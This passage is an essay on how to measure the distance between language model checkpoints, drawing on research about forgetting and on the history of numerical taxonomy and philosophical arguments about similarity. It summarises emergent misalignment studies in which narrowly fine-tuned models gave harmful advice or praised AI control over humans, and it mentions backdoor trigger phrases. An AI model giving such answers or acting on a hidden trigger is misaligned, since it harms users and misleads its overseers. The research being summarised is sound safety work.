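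KL on the new task has no such guarantee. Luo and colleagues conclude that it can replace KL on the old task only when the two tasks are close. That may be too strict, since a measure can predict well without a guarantee, as KL on handwritten digits did for clothing. But without a guarantee, success in one setting doesn't ensure that the measure will work in another.

Their experiments show that RL can cause a lot of forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads both images and text, on five tasks in succession, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With one RL method, GSPO, average accuracy fell from 70.1 per cent when they tested each task straight after training on it to 55.9 per cent at the end of the sequence. With their own method, which restrains the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, the average fell only from 69.7 to 67.3 per cent, and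 KL on the earlier tasks stayed much lower than with GSPO. This fits their argument, but comparing two training methods does not test how well KL on old tasks predicts forgetting across many models.

Penalising KL computed from the current task was less effective. At this model size, the penalty raised final accuracy under another RL method from 48.5 to 52.2 per cent, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain across the three sizes they tried.

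Researchers studying the same subject do not all measure KL on the same inputs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which also compares supervised training and RL, computes KL from the base model on the tasks that the model is supposed to retain. A reader who sees only "KL from the base model" in two papers could easily mistake two different measurements for the same one.

Whether RL changes a model less than supervised training may depend on what the model could do beforehand and which part of its output researchers examine. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on arithmetic word problems with each method, then gave other models part of the trained models' written reasoning and asked them to guess the final answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, which could solve hardly any of the problems before training,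 the reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after supervised training. For the Qwen model, which could already solve many of them, there was almost no difference. This test measures readability on one dataset rather than distance from the base model, so the results don't contradict *RL's Razor*, but they suggest that RL's advantage may not extend to every kind of change.

### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

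Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or praise for AI control over humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

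Training on secure code did not cause this change, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Someone who looked only at the code in the training data could not have told the harmful version from this harmless one.

The size of the effect varied with the questions. On a broader set that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, about 6 per cent of answers were misaligned, less than a third of the rate on the eight selected questions. Both rates are for the same fine-tuning, and neither is the model's general rate of misalignment. The model also gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to reply in a format that resembled code.

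Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same kind of result in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports instead of code. Some versions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Kaplan's experiments with harmful medical advice showed that the settings matter as well as the questions.

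Adding a few general questions to probes from the fine-tuning domain is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. Fine-tuning can also change a model only on inputs with a particular feature, and an ordinary probe set may contain no such inputs.

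## How numerical taxonomists tried to measure overall similarity

The numerical taxonomists of the 1950s and 1960s hoped to record so many characters of each organism that the choice of characters would no longer matter. They supported this plan with a testable theory about genes.

### Classification by expert judgement

Taxonomists at the time had no agreed rules for choosing and analysing specimens, and learned what worked for their own group of organisms, as Sterner and Lidgard explain in *The normative structure of mathematization in systematic biology* (2014). In 1942 the zoologist Ernst Mayr wrote that the best textbook was usually a good monograph on the group in question. He wanted classifications to help explain evolution. He used the geographical pattern of populations to decide whether two of them were separate species or subspecies of the same species, but this still required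 an expert's judgement.

In 1961 the palaeontologist Simpson listed eight steps in a taxonomist's work, from selecting specimens to naming groups, but added that taxonomists went through them with much "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Backtracking let experts use everything they knew, but it made their results hard to check. A taxonomist could treat a character as important because it fitted a supposed line of descent, then cite the same character as evidence for that descent.

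Numerical taxonomy grew out of frustration with this way of working. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, traces it to three groups of researchers who published their main papers between June 1957 and July 1958.

Peter Sneath had trained in medicine and was studying infections by Chromobacterium bacteria. His 38 strains fell into two broad groups, and he wanted to know whether these were different species. He found that bacteriologists emphasised some characters over others for no clear reason and proposed evolutionary histories they could not justify.

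G. A. Harrison wanted to compare ancient human skulls from Mount Carmel, but anthropologists had no defensible way to choose which measurements mattered. He worked with A. J. Cain, a zoologist who had studied land snails and had few fossils to guide him. They decided to use any characters that did not necessarily vary together and weight them equally.

Robert Sokal, an entomologist at the University of Kansas trained in statistics, bet at lunch that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than his colleagues could by traditional methods. One colleague, the bee specialist C. D. Michener, gave him data on 122 characters of 98 species. Michener helped to evaluate the result, which turned out slightly better than his own earlier classification. This was a modest test, because it relied on an expert's opinion to judge a method meant to replace expert opinion. The two men took a couple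 of years to realise that their method measured only resemblance and made no use of evolution.

### From specimens to a tree

Sokal and Sneath set out the full procedure in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). It has seven steps.

1. Choose the units to classify. They can be individuals, species or larger groups, and Sokal and Sneath called them all operational taxonomic units, to avoid arguments about what a species is.
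2. Record many characters for each unit.
3. Code the characters as entries in a table. Each column should hold a single character, which means one that the study cannot logically divide any further. "Red wings with black spots", for example, would become at least two characters, one for colour and one for pattern.
4. Compute the similarity of every pair of units.
5. Join the most similar units into clusters, and the clusters into larger ones, until they form a tree. Biologists call this tree a dendrogram.
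6. Find the characters that best distinguish the clusters.
7. Use those characters to identify new specimens.

Each step used only the output of the one before. Taxonomists who disliked the tree could start again with different specimens, characters or formulas, but they could not adjust the weights halfway through to get the groups they expected.

The simplest similarity is the share of characters on which two units match:

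$$S(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of matching characters}}{\text{number of characters compared}}$$

One minus this share is the disagreement rate, with characters in place of probes. The table below gives invented matches between four insect species, W, X, Y and Z, on six characters of the larva and four of the adult.

| Pair | Larval matches (of 6) | Adult matches (of 4) | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
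| W and X | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Y and Z | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| W and Y | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| X and Z | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| W and Z | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| X and Y | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |

Clustering first joins W with X, and Y with Z, each at a similarity of 0.6. The four similarities between the two clusters average 0.4, so the clusters join at that level.

Sokal and Sneath gave two reasons for weighting all characters equally. They saw no reason to favour one character over another before doing the classification, and they wanted a classification useful to all scientists. The botanist J. S. L. Gilmour had argued in 1940 that a "natural" classification uses all the attributes of the organisms and so serves many purposes, while an "artificial" one uses few attributes and serves few purposes. Sokal and Sneath adopted this idea, calling a classification more natural if people could say more about the members of its groups.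 Sterner finds this second argument vaguer than their statistical one.

Larvae and adults still count in proportion to how many characters each has, just as domains count in proportion to how many prompts each has. Suppose someone adds four more adult characters to the invented table, with the same pattern of matches as the first four. W and X now match on 7 of 14 characters, a similarity of 0.50, while W and Y match on 9, a similarity of 0.64. Clustering now joins W with Y and X with Z, which changes the tree even though every character still counts equally.

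### Why the choice of characters was not supposed to matter

Sokal and Sneath answered this problem by treating visible characters as a sample of the organism's genes. In their view, the true similarity of two organisms was the share of their genetic traits that match, and a taxonomist could estimate it from the characters, much as a pollster estimates public opinion from a sample of voters. This only works if the sample is unbiased, and they relied on three hypotheses to argue that it was.

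According to the nexus hypothesis, more than one gene is likely to affect each character, and most genes affect more than one character. According to the nonspecificity hypothesis, no large class of genes affects only one class of characters, such as those of the skeleton, the leaves or behaviour. If both are true, head characters and leg characters are samples of much the same genes, so neither kind is inherently a better guide to the true similarity. Sokal and Sneath discussed evidence for and against the hypotheses and concluded that both were largely correct in most cases.

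The third, the matches-asymptote hypothesis, is that similarity becomes more stable as the number of characters grows. For characters drawn independently and at random from one fixed population, statistics guarantees this. If a share $p$ of the characters in the population match, the typical error of an estimate from $n$ characters is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.6$, the error is about 0.10 for 25 characters, 0.05 for 100 and 0.025 for 400. Sokal and Sneath calculated from a simple model that even 100 characters would probably sample no more than 15 per cent of the genes, but they did not think this mattered. They were right if the sample was random, because the error then depends mainly on the size of the sample and very little on the share of the population it covers.

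Taxonomists do not draw characters at random, however. They record what they can see and measure, and this is easier for some parts of an organism than for others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two species match on 80 per cent of all possible larval characters and 40 per cent of all possible adult ones. If a share $\lambda$ of the recorded characters comes from larvae, the similarity settles at

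$$S = 0.8\lambda + 0.4(1-\lambda)$$

The figure will settle at 0.8 for someone who records only larval characters and at 0.4 for someone who records only adult characters. Each would have good statistical evidence that recording more characters of the same kind would not change their figure.

If the mix of larval and adult characters keeps changing, the similarity may never settle. Suppose a taxonomist records 10 larval characters, then 100 adult, 1,000 larval, 10,000 adult, and so on. If characters match at the expected rates, the similarity is 0.80 after the first batch, 0.44 after the second, 0.76 after the third and 0.44 after the fourth. It keeps swinging between about 0.44 and 0.76 however many characters the taxonomist adds.

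The nonspecificity hypothesis was meant to rule out such cases. If larval and adult characters match at the same rate, $\lambda$ drops out of the formula and the mix of characters makes no difference. The claim that similarity does not depend on which characters are used therefore rests on nonspecificity, and a stable figure from many characters is no evidence for it.

Nonspecificity, as Sokal and Sneath worded it, is not quite enough to ensure that larvae and adults agree on how similar two species are. Every gene could affect both stages, but some could have strong effects on larvae and faint ones on adults. Two species that differed mainly in those genes would have very different larvae and nearly identical adults. For the two stages to agree, the effects of the genes must also be spread fairly evenly between them. Sokal and Sneath also wanted to use only characters that genes determine,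 but Sterner points out that it is unclear how they proposed to identify them.

### Larvae against adults

Insects that go through metamorphosis allow a direct test of the nonspecificity hypothesis. A mosquito larva swims and the adult flies, so taxonomists record largely different characters for them, but both develop from the same genes. If the hypothesis is right, a classification of species by their larvae should match a classification by their adults. F. James Rohlf made this comparison for *Aedes*, a large genus of mosquitoes, in his Kansas dissertation, *A Numerical Taxonomic Study of the Genus Aedes* (1962), and in a paper, *Congruence of larval and adult classifications in Aedes* (1963).

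This is a much harder test than splitting one list of characters at random. Two random halves of a long enough list of adult characters should agree whether or not the hypothesis is true, because they come from the same population. A test on language models as demanding as the mosquito test would compare distances from two different kinds of probe, such as code and borderline requests.

Taxonomists call the agreement between such classifications congruence and measure it in several ways. One is to correlate the two tables of similarities. In the invented table, the larval and adult similarities have a correlation of −0.69, so pairs of species with similar larvae tend to have dissimilar adults. Another is to build a tree from each table and count the groups that appear in both. The larval tree pairs W with X and Y with Z, while the adult tree pairs W with Y and X with Z, so they share no pairs.

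The two measures can also give very different answers. Suppose one tree of six species joins a with b, then adds c, d, e and f one at a time. Its groups smaller than the whole set are ab, abc, abcd and abcde. A second tree is the same except that a has moved next to f, which makes the groups bc, bcd, bcde and af. The trees have none of these groups in common, although only one species has moved. Of the 15 pairwise similarities, the 10 that don't involve a could be the same in both tables, so the correlation between the tables could still be high.

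By 1984 biologists had made many comparisons of this kind. *Taxonomic Congruence* (Crisci, 1984) concluded that they had rarely found perfect congruence, although the nonspecificity hypothesis implied that they would if they followed the right steps. Perfect congruence is a strict standard, because two samples of 70 characters from the same population will differ somewhat by chance, and small differences can rearrange a tree when several species are about equally similar. Disagreement between larval and adult classifications would count against nonspecificity only if it were greater than the disagreement between classifications based on two random samples of mixed characters.

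Crisci attributed the disagreement to biological causes as well as to chance and errors of method. One of these causes was mosaic evolution, in which some parts of an organism change faster than others. For example, if a species moves to a new kind of pool, its larvae may change a great deal while its adults stay much the same. The species would then differ from its relatives more as larvae than as adults, and measuring more characters would only make this discrepancy clearer.

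### Resemblance and descent

Many biologists objected to numerical taxonomy for a more basic reason, which was that they wanted classifications to reflect descent. Three schools formed around this issue. Pheneticists, whose name comes from a term Cain coined, grouped organisms by resemblance and left evolutionary history for later. Numerical taxonomy was the most developed form of phenetics. Cladists grouped organisms only by common ancestry, following the German entomologist Willi Hennig, whose 1950 book appeared in English in 1966. Evolutionary taxonomists, including Mayr and Simpson, considered both ancestry and how much each group had changed.

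The schools classify crocodiles differently. Crocodiles look more like lizards than like birds, but they share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards. A pheneticist who compared their general anatomy would probably group them with lizards, while a cladist groups them with birds because of that ancestor. An evolutionary taxonomist accepts that relationship but gives birds their own class because birds have changed so much.

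When lineages change at different rates, the species that are most alike may not be the most closely related. In an invented example, biologists record 100 characters for three species, P, Q and R. P and Q share a more recent ancestor than either shares with R, and each change affects a different character. After the shared lineage of P and Q split from R's, 5 characters changed in it before P and Q separated. Since they separated, 5 more have changed in P and 40 in Q. Ten have changed in R since its lineage split from theirs.

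| Pair | Characters that differ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 5 + 40 = 45 | 0.55 |
| P and R | 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 | 0.80 |
| Q and R | 5 + 40 + 10 = 55 | 0.45 |

P is by far most similar to R, although its closest relative is Q. A cladist would look for the five characters that changed in the common ancestor of P and Q, because only these are evidence that the two belong together. Most of the characters that P and R share are ones that have changed in neither. Sampling more characters would give a more precise estimate of the similarity between P and R, but it would not make similarity a better guide to descent if the lineages had changed at the same unequal rates in the new characters. Behavioural distance has the same weakness as evidence of which model another came from, because heavy fine-tuning can make a model behave very differently from its own base.

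The pheneticists replied that biologists cannot observe descent directly and have to infer it from characters. They argued that a classification therefore had to come first, and that anyone who used evolutionary conclusions to build one was reasoning in a circle. Hennig had already considered this charge. He compared his method to checking a whole against its parts and then the parts against the whole, and thought the circle was a problem in formal logic but not in practical research. For instance, a taxonomist can check a family tree drawn from anatomy against where the species live. This is a fair reply when the second source of evidence is independent, but not when a taxonomist first weights characters to fit a tree and then presents the tree as a finding.

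### The congruence dispute

In 1978 M. F. Mickevich used congruence to compare phenetic and cladistic methods. By then cladists also had computer methods, so both schools could turn the same table of characters into a tree. Rohlf, Colless and Hart (1983) explain in *Taxonomic Congruence* that the issue was which methods gave more stable classifications when researchers switched from one class of characters to another, such as from larvae to adults, or from anatomy to proteins separated with an electric field. Mickevich tried eight methods on nine data sets and concluded that the cladistic classifications were more stable. Schuh and Polhemus, and then Schuh and Farris, reached the same conclusion from studies of the Leptopodomorpha, a group of true bugs.

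This was an awkward result for the pheneticists, who had promised classifications that did not depend on the characters. In 1980, Rohlf and Sokal criticised the design and methods of Mickevich's study. She replied the same year that they had misunderstood it, and she presented new results after changing some of her methods. Colless published a reappraisal of the congruence between body measurements and enzyme variants in Menidia, a genus of small fish, and Sokal and Rohlf re-examined the data on true bugs. Rohlf, Colless and Hart then reanalysed Mickevich's data. None of these critics could confirm that cladistic classifications were more stable.

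Both sides broadly understood congruence to mean that different characters should lead to the same groups. Turning that idea into a number was harder, and Rohlf wrote a separate paper in 1982 on the indices that biologists used to compare classifications. As the example of six species shows, an index that counts shared groups can fall from its highest value to zero when one species moves. Such an index can also depend on how many groups a method produces. A comparison of eight methods may therefore partly measure the shapes of the trees those methods tend to build.

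High congruence also does not make a classification correct. A method that arranged species alphabetically would always give the same tree for larvae and adults, but it would be useless. Stability is worth having only in a method that responds to the characters, and two methods that respond to different things may not serve the same purpose.

Crisci's paper develops this last point, which may be the most useful thing to come out of the dispute. He argues that all the characters of a species have the same branching history because they descended together through the same ancestors. A cladist tries to recover that history, so if larvae and adults give different trees, at least one tree must be wrong. (There are exceptions, such as bacteria, which can pick up genes from other species and so may carry genes with different ancestries.) But the larvae of a group of species need not have changed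 as much as the adults, or resemble each other as closely, so a pheneticist who gets different trees from them may have measured both correctly. Crisci therefore considers congruence a good criterion for cladistics but a doubtful one for phenetics and evolutionary taxonomy, because the disagreement could come from things that those two schools want their classifications to reflect.

This defence lets pheneticists argue that neither similarity is a mistake, but they must then accept that similarity in larvae and similarity in adults are different quantities. Anyone who wants one overall figure has to decide how much each should count, a decision the nonspecificity hypothesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

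### What survived

Sterner reports that microbiologists valued numerical taxonomy highly, botanists moderately and zoologists only occasionally. One likely reason is that bacteria have few visible features and have left few fossils useful for classification, so microbiologists had less to lose by giving up evolutionary judgement. Sneath's original complaint about arbitrary emphasis on particular characters also came from his work on bacteria.

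In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short note on the 1973 book *Numerical Taxonomy*, which he wrote with Sokal, Sneath still described the method as using many equally weighted characters to produce "objective groupings". More than 2,015 publications had cited the book by then. That is good evidence of its influence, but the count doesn't show how many people accepted the claim to objectivity and how many only wanted a clustering method.

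The practical methods of numerical taxonomy spread well beyond phenetics. Sokal and Sneath helped to build a system for distributing taxonomic software, with algorithms published in a specialised journal and programs sold on magnetic tape. Cladists rejected overall similarity, but they still started from a table of characters and produced a tree. James Farris, who became a leading cladist, agreed with the numerical taxonomists in his early work that taxonomists should analyse large numbers of characters mathematically. He also offered a better solution to a computational problem that Sokal and Joseph Camin had posed.

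The division of labour also survived, with specialists in particular organisms filling in the table and specialists in method working out how to turn it into a tree. Brent Mishler, a botanist whom Sterner quotes, complained in 2005 that theorists had put by far the most effort into building trees, even though systematists spend 95 per cent of their time gathering and analyzing characters and less than 5 per cent turning them into a tree. An error in the choice of characters affects every later calculation, and no formula for building trees can remove it.

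Sokal and Sneath gave a reason why a large collection of characters should represent the whole organism. Sterner concludes that their reason was insufficient and that biologists have not found a clear replacement, though many still treat anatomical characters as if they were a statistical sample.

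## Whether an objective overall distance exists

Sneath called the groupings of numerical taxonomy objective, and people could say the same of a distance computed from a public list of probes. Whether they would be right depends on which of at least three senses of "objective" they mean.

### Three senses of "objective"

A measurement is repeatable if other people who follow the same procedure get the same result, apart from noise. It is independent of interests if the result does not depend on what the person measuring cares about. It is factual if the result is true of the things compared. Sokal and Sneath wanted all three. They relied on a fixed procedure to make results repeatable, equal weighting to make them independent of interests, and their theory about genes to make them factual.

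A fixed public probe set makes a distance repeatable if its publishers also fix the settings, the scoring rules and the number of answers to draw, and if the models stay available. The distance is still only partly independent of people's interests. Users of the set cannot pick probes to favour one model, but the compilers' reasons for including some probes and leaving out others still affect every result.

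Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 12 per cent of such a set (an invented figure). This figure depends on the probes as well as the checkpoints, so using it as a measure of overall difference would require a reason to think that other probes would give about the same result. The nonspecificity hypothesis was meant to provide such a reason for organisms. A counterpart for language models would be that fine-tuning changes every domain by about the same amount, but the uneven changes in the versions of Qwen3-8B contradict this.

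A result can depend on someone's interests and still be factual. For example, a company might ask how often an update will change the answers its customers get. It chose that question because of its interests, but the answer depends on how the two versions behave.

### What counts as the same character

In *Contemporary Systematic Philosophies* (1970), the philosopher David Hull challenged the idea that pheneticists could do without theory. Before taxonomists can record whether two organisms match on a character, they must decide which of their features correspond, and Hull argued that this decision already uses theory. For example, a bird and a bat match if the character is "has wings", but a biologist who believes that their wings evolved separately might record them as two different characters. The data table would then contain conclusions about evolution, which the pheneticists had meant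 to leave until later.

This objection is weaker if biologists can match parts without a theory of evolution, and history suggests that they can. As Brady points out in *On the Independence of Systematics*, Darwin thought that earlier naturalists had already established homology, the correspondence between parts of different species, and he used it as evidence for his theory. Matching parts therefore need not rely on circular reasoning, but it still takes judgement about which parts have the same place in a common body plan.

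Probes are easier to match across models than body parts are across species, because two models can receive exactly the same text. The models' answers are harder to match than the probes. Suppose one checkpoint refuses a request and cites the law, while another refuses and suggests a helpline. Their answers match if the table records only whether the model refused, but not if it records whether the user got any help. Whoever designs the table has to decide which differences matter.

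Hull also reported that pheneticists had come to admit that many measures of overall similarity were equally good. If those measures put the same organisms in different orders, there is no reason to treat any one order as the overall one. How much this matters depends on how often the measures disagree. Most changes of formula barely affected Qiao and colleagues' ranking, but a change of benchmark reversed the order of two compressed versions of Yi 34B.

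### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised an objection that applies even if everyone agrees on the characters. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of a 1972 essay, he argues that calling two things similar means little until someone specifies in what respects. He compares similarity to motion, since an object moves only relative to a frame of reference.

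Naming the respects in which two things are compared often does not settle how similar they are, because people also weight those respects differently. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares mainly about its weight and the passengers about its destination and owner. In another of Goodman's examples, one glass contains water, a second hydrochloric acid and a third water with red vegetable dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person has good reason to group the water with the dyed water. Two checkpoints can likewise match on thousands of probes and differ on the few that matter most to a particular user.

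Goodman doubts that even simple qualities have a single natural order. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but many listeners would find the two Cs more alike. Choosing a formula for the distance between two answers to a single probe raises the same problem. A formula that counts changed characters would put "5 mg" closer to "50 mg", which is ten times the dose, than to "five milligrams", which is the same dose.

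He also claims that naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant, because saying that they are similar in being red only means that both are red. This is less of a problem for a distance, because saying that two checkpoints disagree on 3 per cent of 10,000 code probes summarises too many comparisons to read one by one. But the argument is a good reason to keep the words "code probes" in the statement.

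### The ugly duckling theorem

Giving equal weight to every respect in which models can differ does not easily avoid the need to choose among them. The invented table below illustrates the difficulty by showing how four checkpoints respond to two requests that differ only in the asker's nationality.

| Checkpoint | Refuses request 1 | Refuses request 2 | Treats the two differently |
|---|---|---|---|
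| A | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | no | yes |

If we compare the checkpoints' responses to the two requests, A differs from B on two properties and from D on one. A researcher interested in fairness might instead record the response to request 1 and whether the checkpoint treats the two requests differently. This description contains the same information, because it determines the response to request 2. But A now differs from B on one property and from D on two. If all three properties count equally, every pair of checkpoints differs on exactly two.

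The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that the differences always even out in this way when the list contains every possible property. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

We can prove it for four checkpoints by treating each yes-or-no property as the set of checkpoints that have it. Each checkpoint is either in or out of the set, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible properties. The table sorts them by whether A and B have them. For instance, "ACD" is the property that A, C and D have but B lacks.

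| Which of A and B have the property | Properties |
|---|---|
| Both | AB, ABC, ABD, ABCD |
| Neither | the property that no checkpoint has, C, D, CD |
| Only A | A, AC, AD, ACD |
| Only B | B, BC, BD, BCD |

A and B differ on the eight properties in the last two rows. Any other pair gives the same count, because whichever two checkpoints we pick, the remaining two can each have the property or lack it, which makes four properties in every row. With $n$ checkpoints there are $2^{n-2}$ properties in each row, so every pair differs on

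$$2 \times 2^{n-2} = 2^{n-1}$$

properties, or exactly half of the total. Goodman gives the same argument but leaves out the property that nothing has. For four things, that makes 15 properties. Any two of the things share four, differ on eight and both lack three.

Some pairs of checkpoints may still be closer than others in a useful sense, but the theorem means that counting properties can show this only if someone leaves properties out or gives some of them less weight. Sokal and Sneath gave equal weight to the characters they had recorded, but those were only a small selection of the possible ones.

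### Why nobody has to count every property

The natural reply is that nobody needs to count all possible properties equally. Some of the 16 are contrived, such as "refuses request 2 or answers request 1", and with more checkpoints most would be contrived. This idea is old. In a passage from Plato quoted in *Similarity* (Evolving Thoughts, 2010), Protagoras grants that anything resembles anything else in some way, but says it is unfair to call two things alike because of one small point in common.

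It is harder to say which properties should count. We could rule out the random groupings that sets allow by requiring that only significantly similar things share a property. But Quine (1969) objected in *Natural Kinds* that we would then need to understand similarity before we could say what a property is, so defining similarity through such properties would be no better than leaving it undefined.

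A more recent proposal gives simpler properties more weight. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, treats a property as a computer program that lists the objects that have it, and gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $e^{-\beta\ell}$. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the measure favours short programs. If $Z(x)$ is the total weight of the programs whose lists include $x$, and $Z(x,y)$ is the total for those that include both $x$ and $y$, the cost of adding $y$ to $x$ is

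$$W(x \to x,y) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{Z(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

The fewer bits it takes to add an item, the more similar it is to $x$. When $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. In an invented example, suppose that only three programs list $x$, and that they are 3, 4 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which add up to 7/32. If $y$ is on only the first list, adding it takes log₂(7/4) = 0.81 bits. If $z$ is on only the other two, adding it takes log₂(7/3) = 1.22 bits. So $y$ is more similar to $x$ than $z$ is, although it shares fewer properties with $x$.

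As $\beta$ approaches zero, all programs count almost equally and the objects become indistinguishable, as in the ugly duckling theorem. When $\beta$ is very large, only the shortest programs matter, and the measure becomes the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Imafuku therefore shows that a general rule can separate objects without anyone weighting the properties one by one. But someone still has to choose $\beta$, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the shortest lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could exceed the differences between a few checkpoints.

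Goodman's invented word "grue" illustrates the problem of language. An object is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. "Grue" needs a long definition in English, where "green" is a basic word, but the reverse would be true in a language whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) classes grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language. The same choice arises in practice, because either "refuses request 2" or "treats the two differently" can be the basic entry in the table.

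In *Pheneticism reconsidered*, Lewens (2012) supports a modest pheneticism as one part of a pluralist view of taxonomy. He argues that microbiologists and botanists still use phenetic methods, that overall similarity is a defensible idea, and that even critics such as Quine implicitly accept it. Continued use of a method does not prove that its results are independent of interests. But a pluralist doesn't need a single measure that is correct for every purpose, so this position is easier to defend than the original pheneticism.

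Claims about overall similarity are most convincing when the differences between models are very large. It is hard to think of a sensible set of questions on which GPT-4.1 mini would resemble GPT-2 more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are usually much closer together, so their ranking by distance is more likely to depend on how much weight each question gets.

### Whether two models differ, and by how much

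The choice of weights can affect the size of the distance between two models, but not whether it is zero. This holds if researchers have defined the allowed inputs, the settings and what goes into the table, every input has a weight above zero, and the per-probe difference is zero only for identical entries. The distance is then zero exactly when the two models match on every allowed input.

One confirmed difference proves that two models differ, but proving that they match requires testing every input or showing from the models' design that their outputs must be the same. Random probes can only put an upper limit on how common differences are. If two models with repeatable answers match on all of $n$ random probes, one can be 95 per cent confident that they differ on less than about $3/n$ of the inputs the probes were drawn from, since $(1-3/n)^n$ is about 0.05 for large $n$. With 3,000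 probes the limit is 0.1 per cent, which would still allow 1,000 changed answers a day in a service that receives a million requests a day.

If the table records probabilities, two fine-tuned versions of a model nearly always differ somewhere in it, because even a small update to the parameters is likely to change some probability slightly. Measuring how much they differ, rather than whether they do, requires giving weights to the probes. There are at least three ways to get these weights without simply choosing a list of probes: use the frequency of real requests, look for the worst case, or fit the weights to the models' known ancestry.

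### The average over actual use

If a share $p(x)$ of the requests that people send are $x$, the average difference over actual use is

$$d_{\text{use}}(A,B) = \sum_x p(x)\,\delta(A_x,B_x)$$

The weights are now frequencies that a company can estimate from its records. The distance also has a clear meaning. With a disagreement rate of 0.02 and a million requests a day, an update will change about 20,000 answers a day. This is the right distance for someone who runs one service and wants to know how many answers will change.

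The distance depends on the service, because a programming tool and a medical helpline receive different requests. Even for one service, someone has to decide whether to give equal weight to each request or to each user. Suppose that one user sends 900 code requests and 100 others each send one borderline request. Code makes up 90 per cent of the requests, but only about 1 per cent of the users send it. In the earlier example of checkpoints that change places, B would be further from the base model if each request counted equally, and C would be further if each user did.

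Users may also change their requests in response to the model. If an update makes a model refuse a certain kind of request, people may stop sending it, so a distance measured on later records will give little weight to that change. Records from before the update avoid this problem but omit anything people start asking for afterwards.

A request's frequency is also different from its importance. A question about an overdose may be one request in 100,000, but most people would care more about a change in that answer than in the wording of a birthday message. One could multiply each request's frequency by the harm a wrong answer would do, but people would have to agree on how large each harm is.

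### The largest difference over all inputs

Another way to avoid weighting the inputs is to take the largest difference on any of them:

$$d_{\max}(A,B) = \max_x \delta(A_x,B_x)$$

If the weights add up to 1, no weighted average can exceed the largest value, so a small maximum guarantees a small distance for every user, whatever they ask. The maximum also reflects rare inputs that an average would hide, such as a secret phrase that makes a fine-tuned model behave dangerously.

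However, the maximum is a poor way to rank checkpoints. If the per-probe difference is 1 for different answers and 0 for identical ones, a single changed answer puts the distance at 1, and nearly all fine-tuned checkpoints will have at least one. A finer formula such as total variation has the same problem. Suppose checkpoint E matches the base model on everything except one string of nonsense, where the total variation is 0.9, while checkpoint F differs by 0.4 on every input. By this measure E is further from the base model, although most users would notice only the change in F.

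No one can compute the maximum by trying every input either, because Llama-3's vocabulary allows about 10^51 different inputs of ten tokens. A search that finds a large difference proves that the maximum is at least that large, but a failed search does not prove that it is small. The maximum also depends on which inputs are allowed. Excluding nonsense strings would reduce E's distance to zero, but someone has to decide which strings are nonsense.

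### The distance that best recovers ancestry

Researchers could also choose probes and weights by testing which ones recover a known family tree. The tree records which model each developer started from, a historical fact that does not depend on the researchers' interests, so it provides an outside check. *PhyloLM* passed a small test of this kind with mathematical contexts and partly failed with code. One might conclude that mathematical contexts give distances closer to the true ones.

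That conclusion would be justified only for questions about ancestry. The best probes for tracing ancestry are those on which fine-tuned models still behave like their base model, such as obscure phrases for them to continue. Fine-tuning has changed behaviour least on these probes, so they may be a poor guide to what it changed.

In an invented example, M1 and M2 are fine-tuned versions of base model M, and N1 is a fine-tuned version of an unrelated base model, N. Developers trained M1 and N1 on the same medical advice and M2 on code. The table shows how many answers differ.

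| Pair | 20 obscure phrases | 80 practical requests | Disagreement on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2, same base | 0 | 40 | 0.40 |
| M1 and N1, same fine-tuning material | 20 | 4 | 0.24 |

By the overall figures, M1 is closer to N1 than to M2, although it is more closely related to M2 by ancestry. Raising the weight of the obscure phrases from 20 per cent to more than 31 per cent would make the distances match the family tree. But it would also make them a worse guide for users who send only practical requests, because M1 disagrees with N1 on 5 per cent of those requests and with M2 on 50 per cent.

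Grouping the Hermes models by base gives a different result from grouping them by fine-tuning recipe. In the test by Wang and colleagues, they resembled their own bases, which is good evidence that tool choices preserve traces of ancestry. It doesn't show that two Hermes models would give users very different advice.

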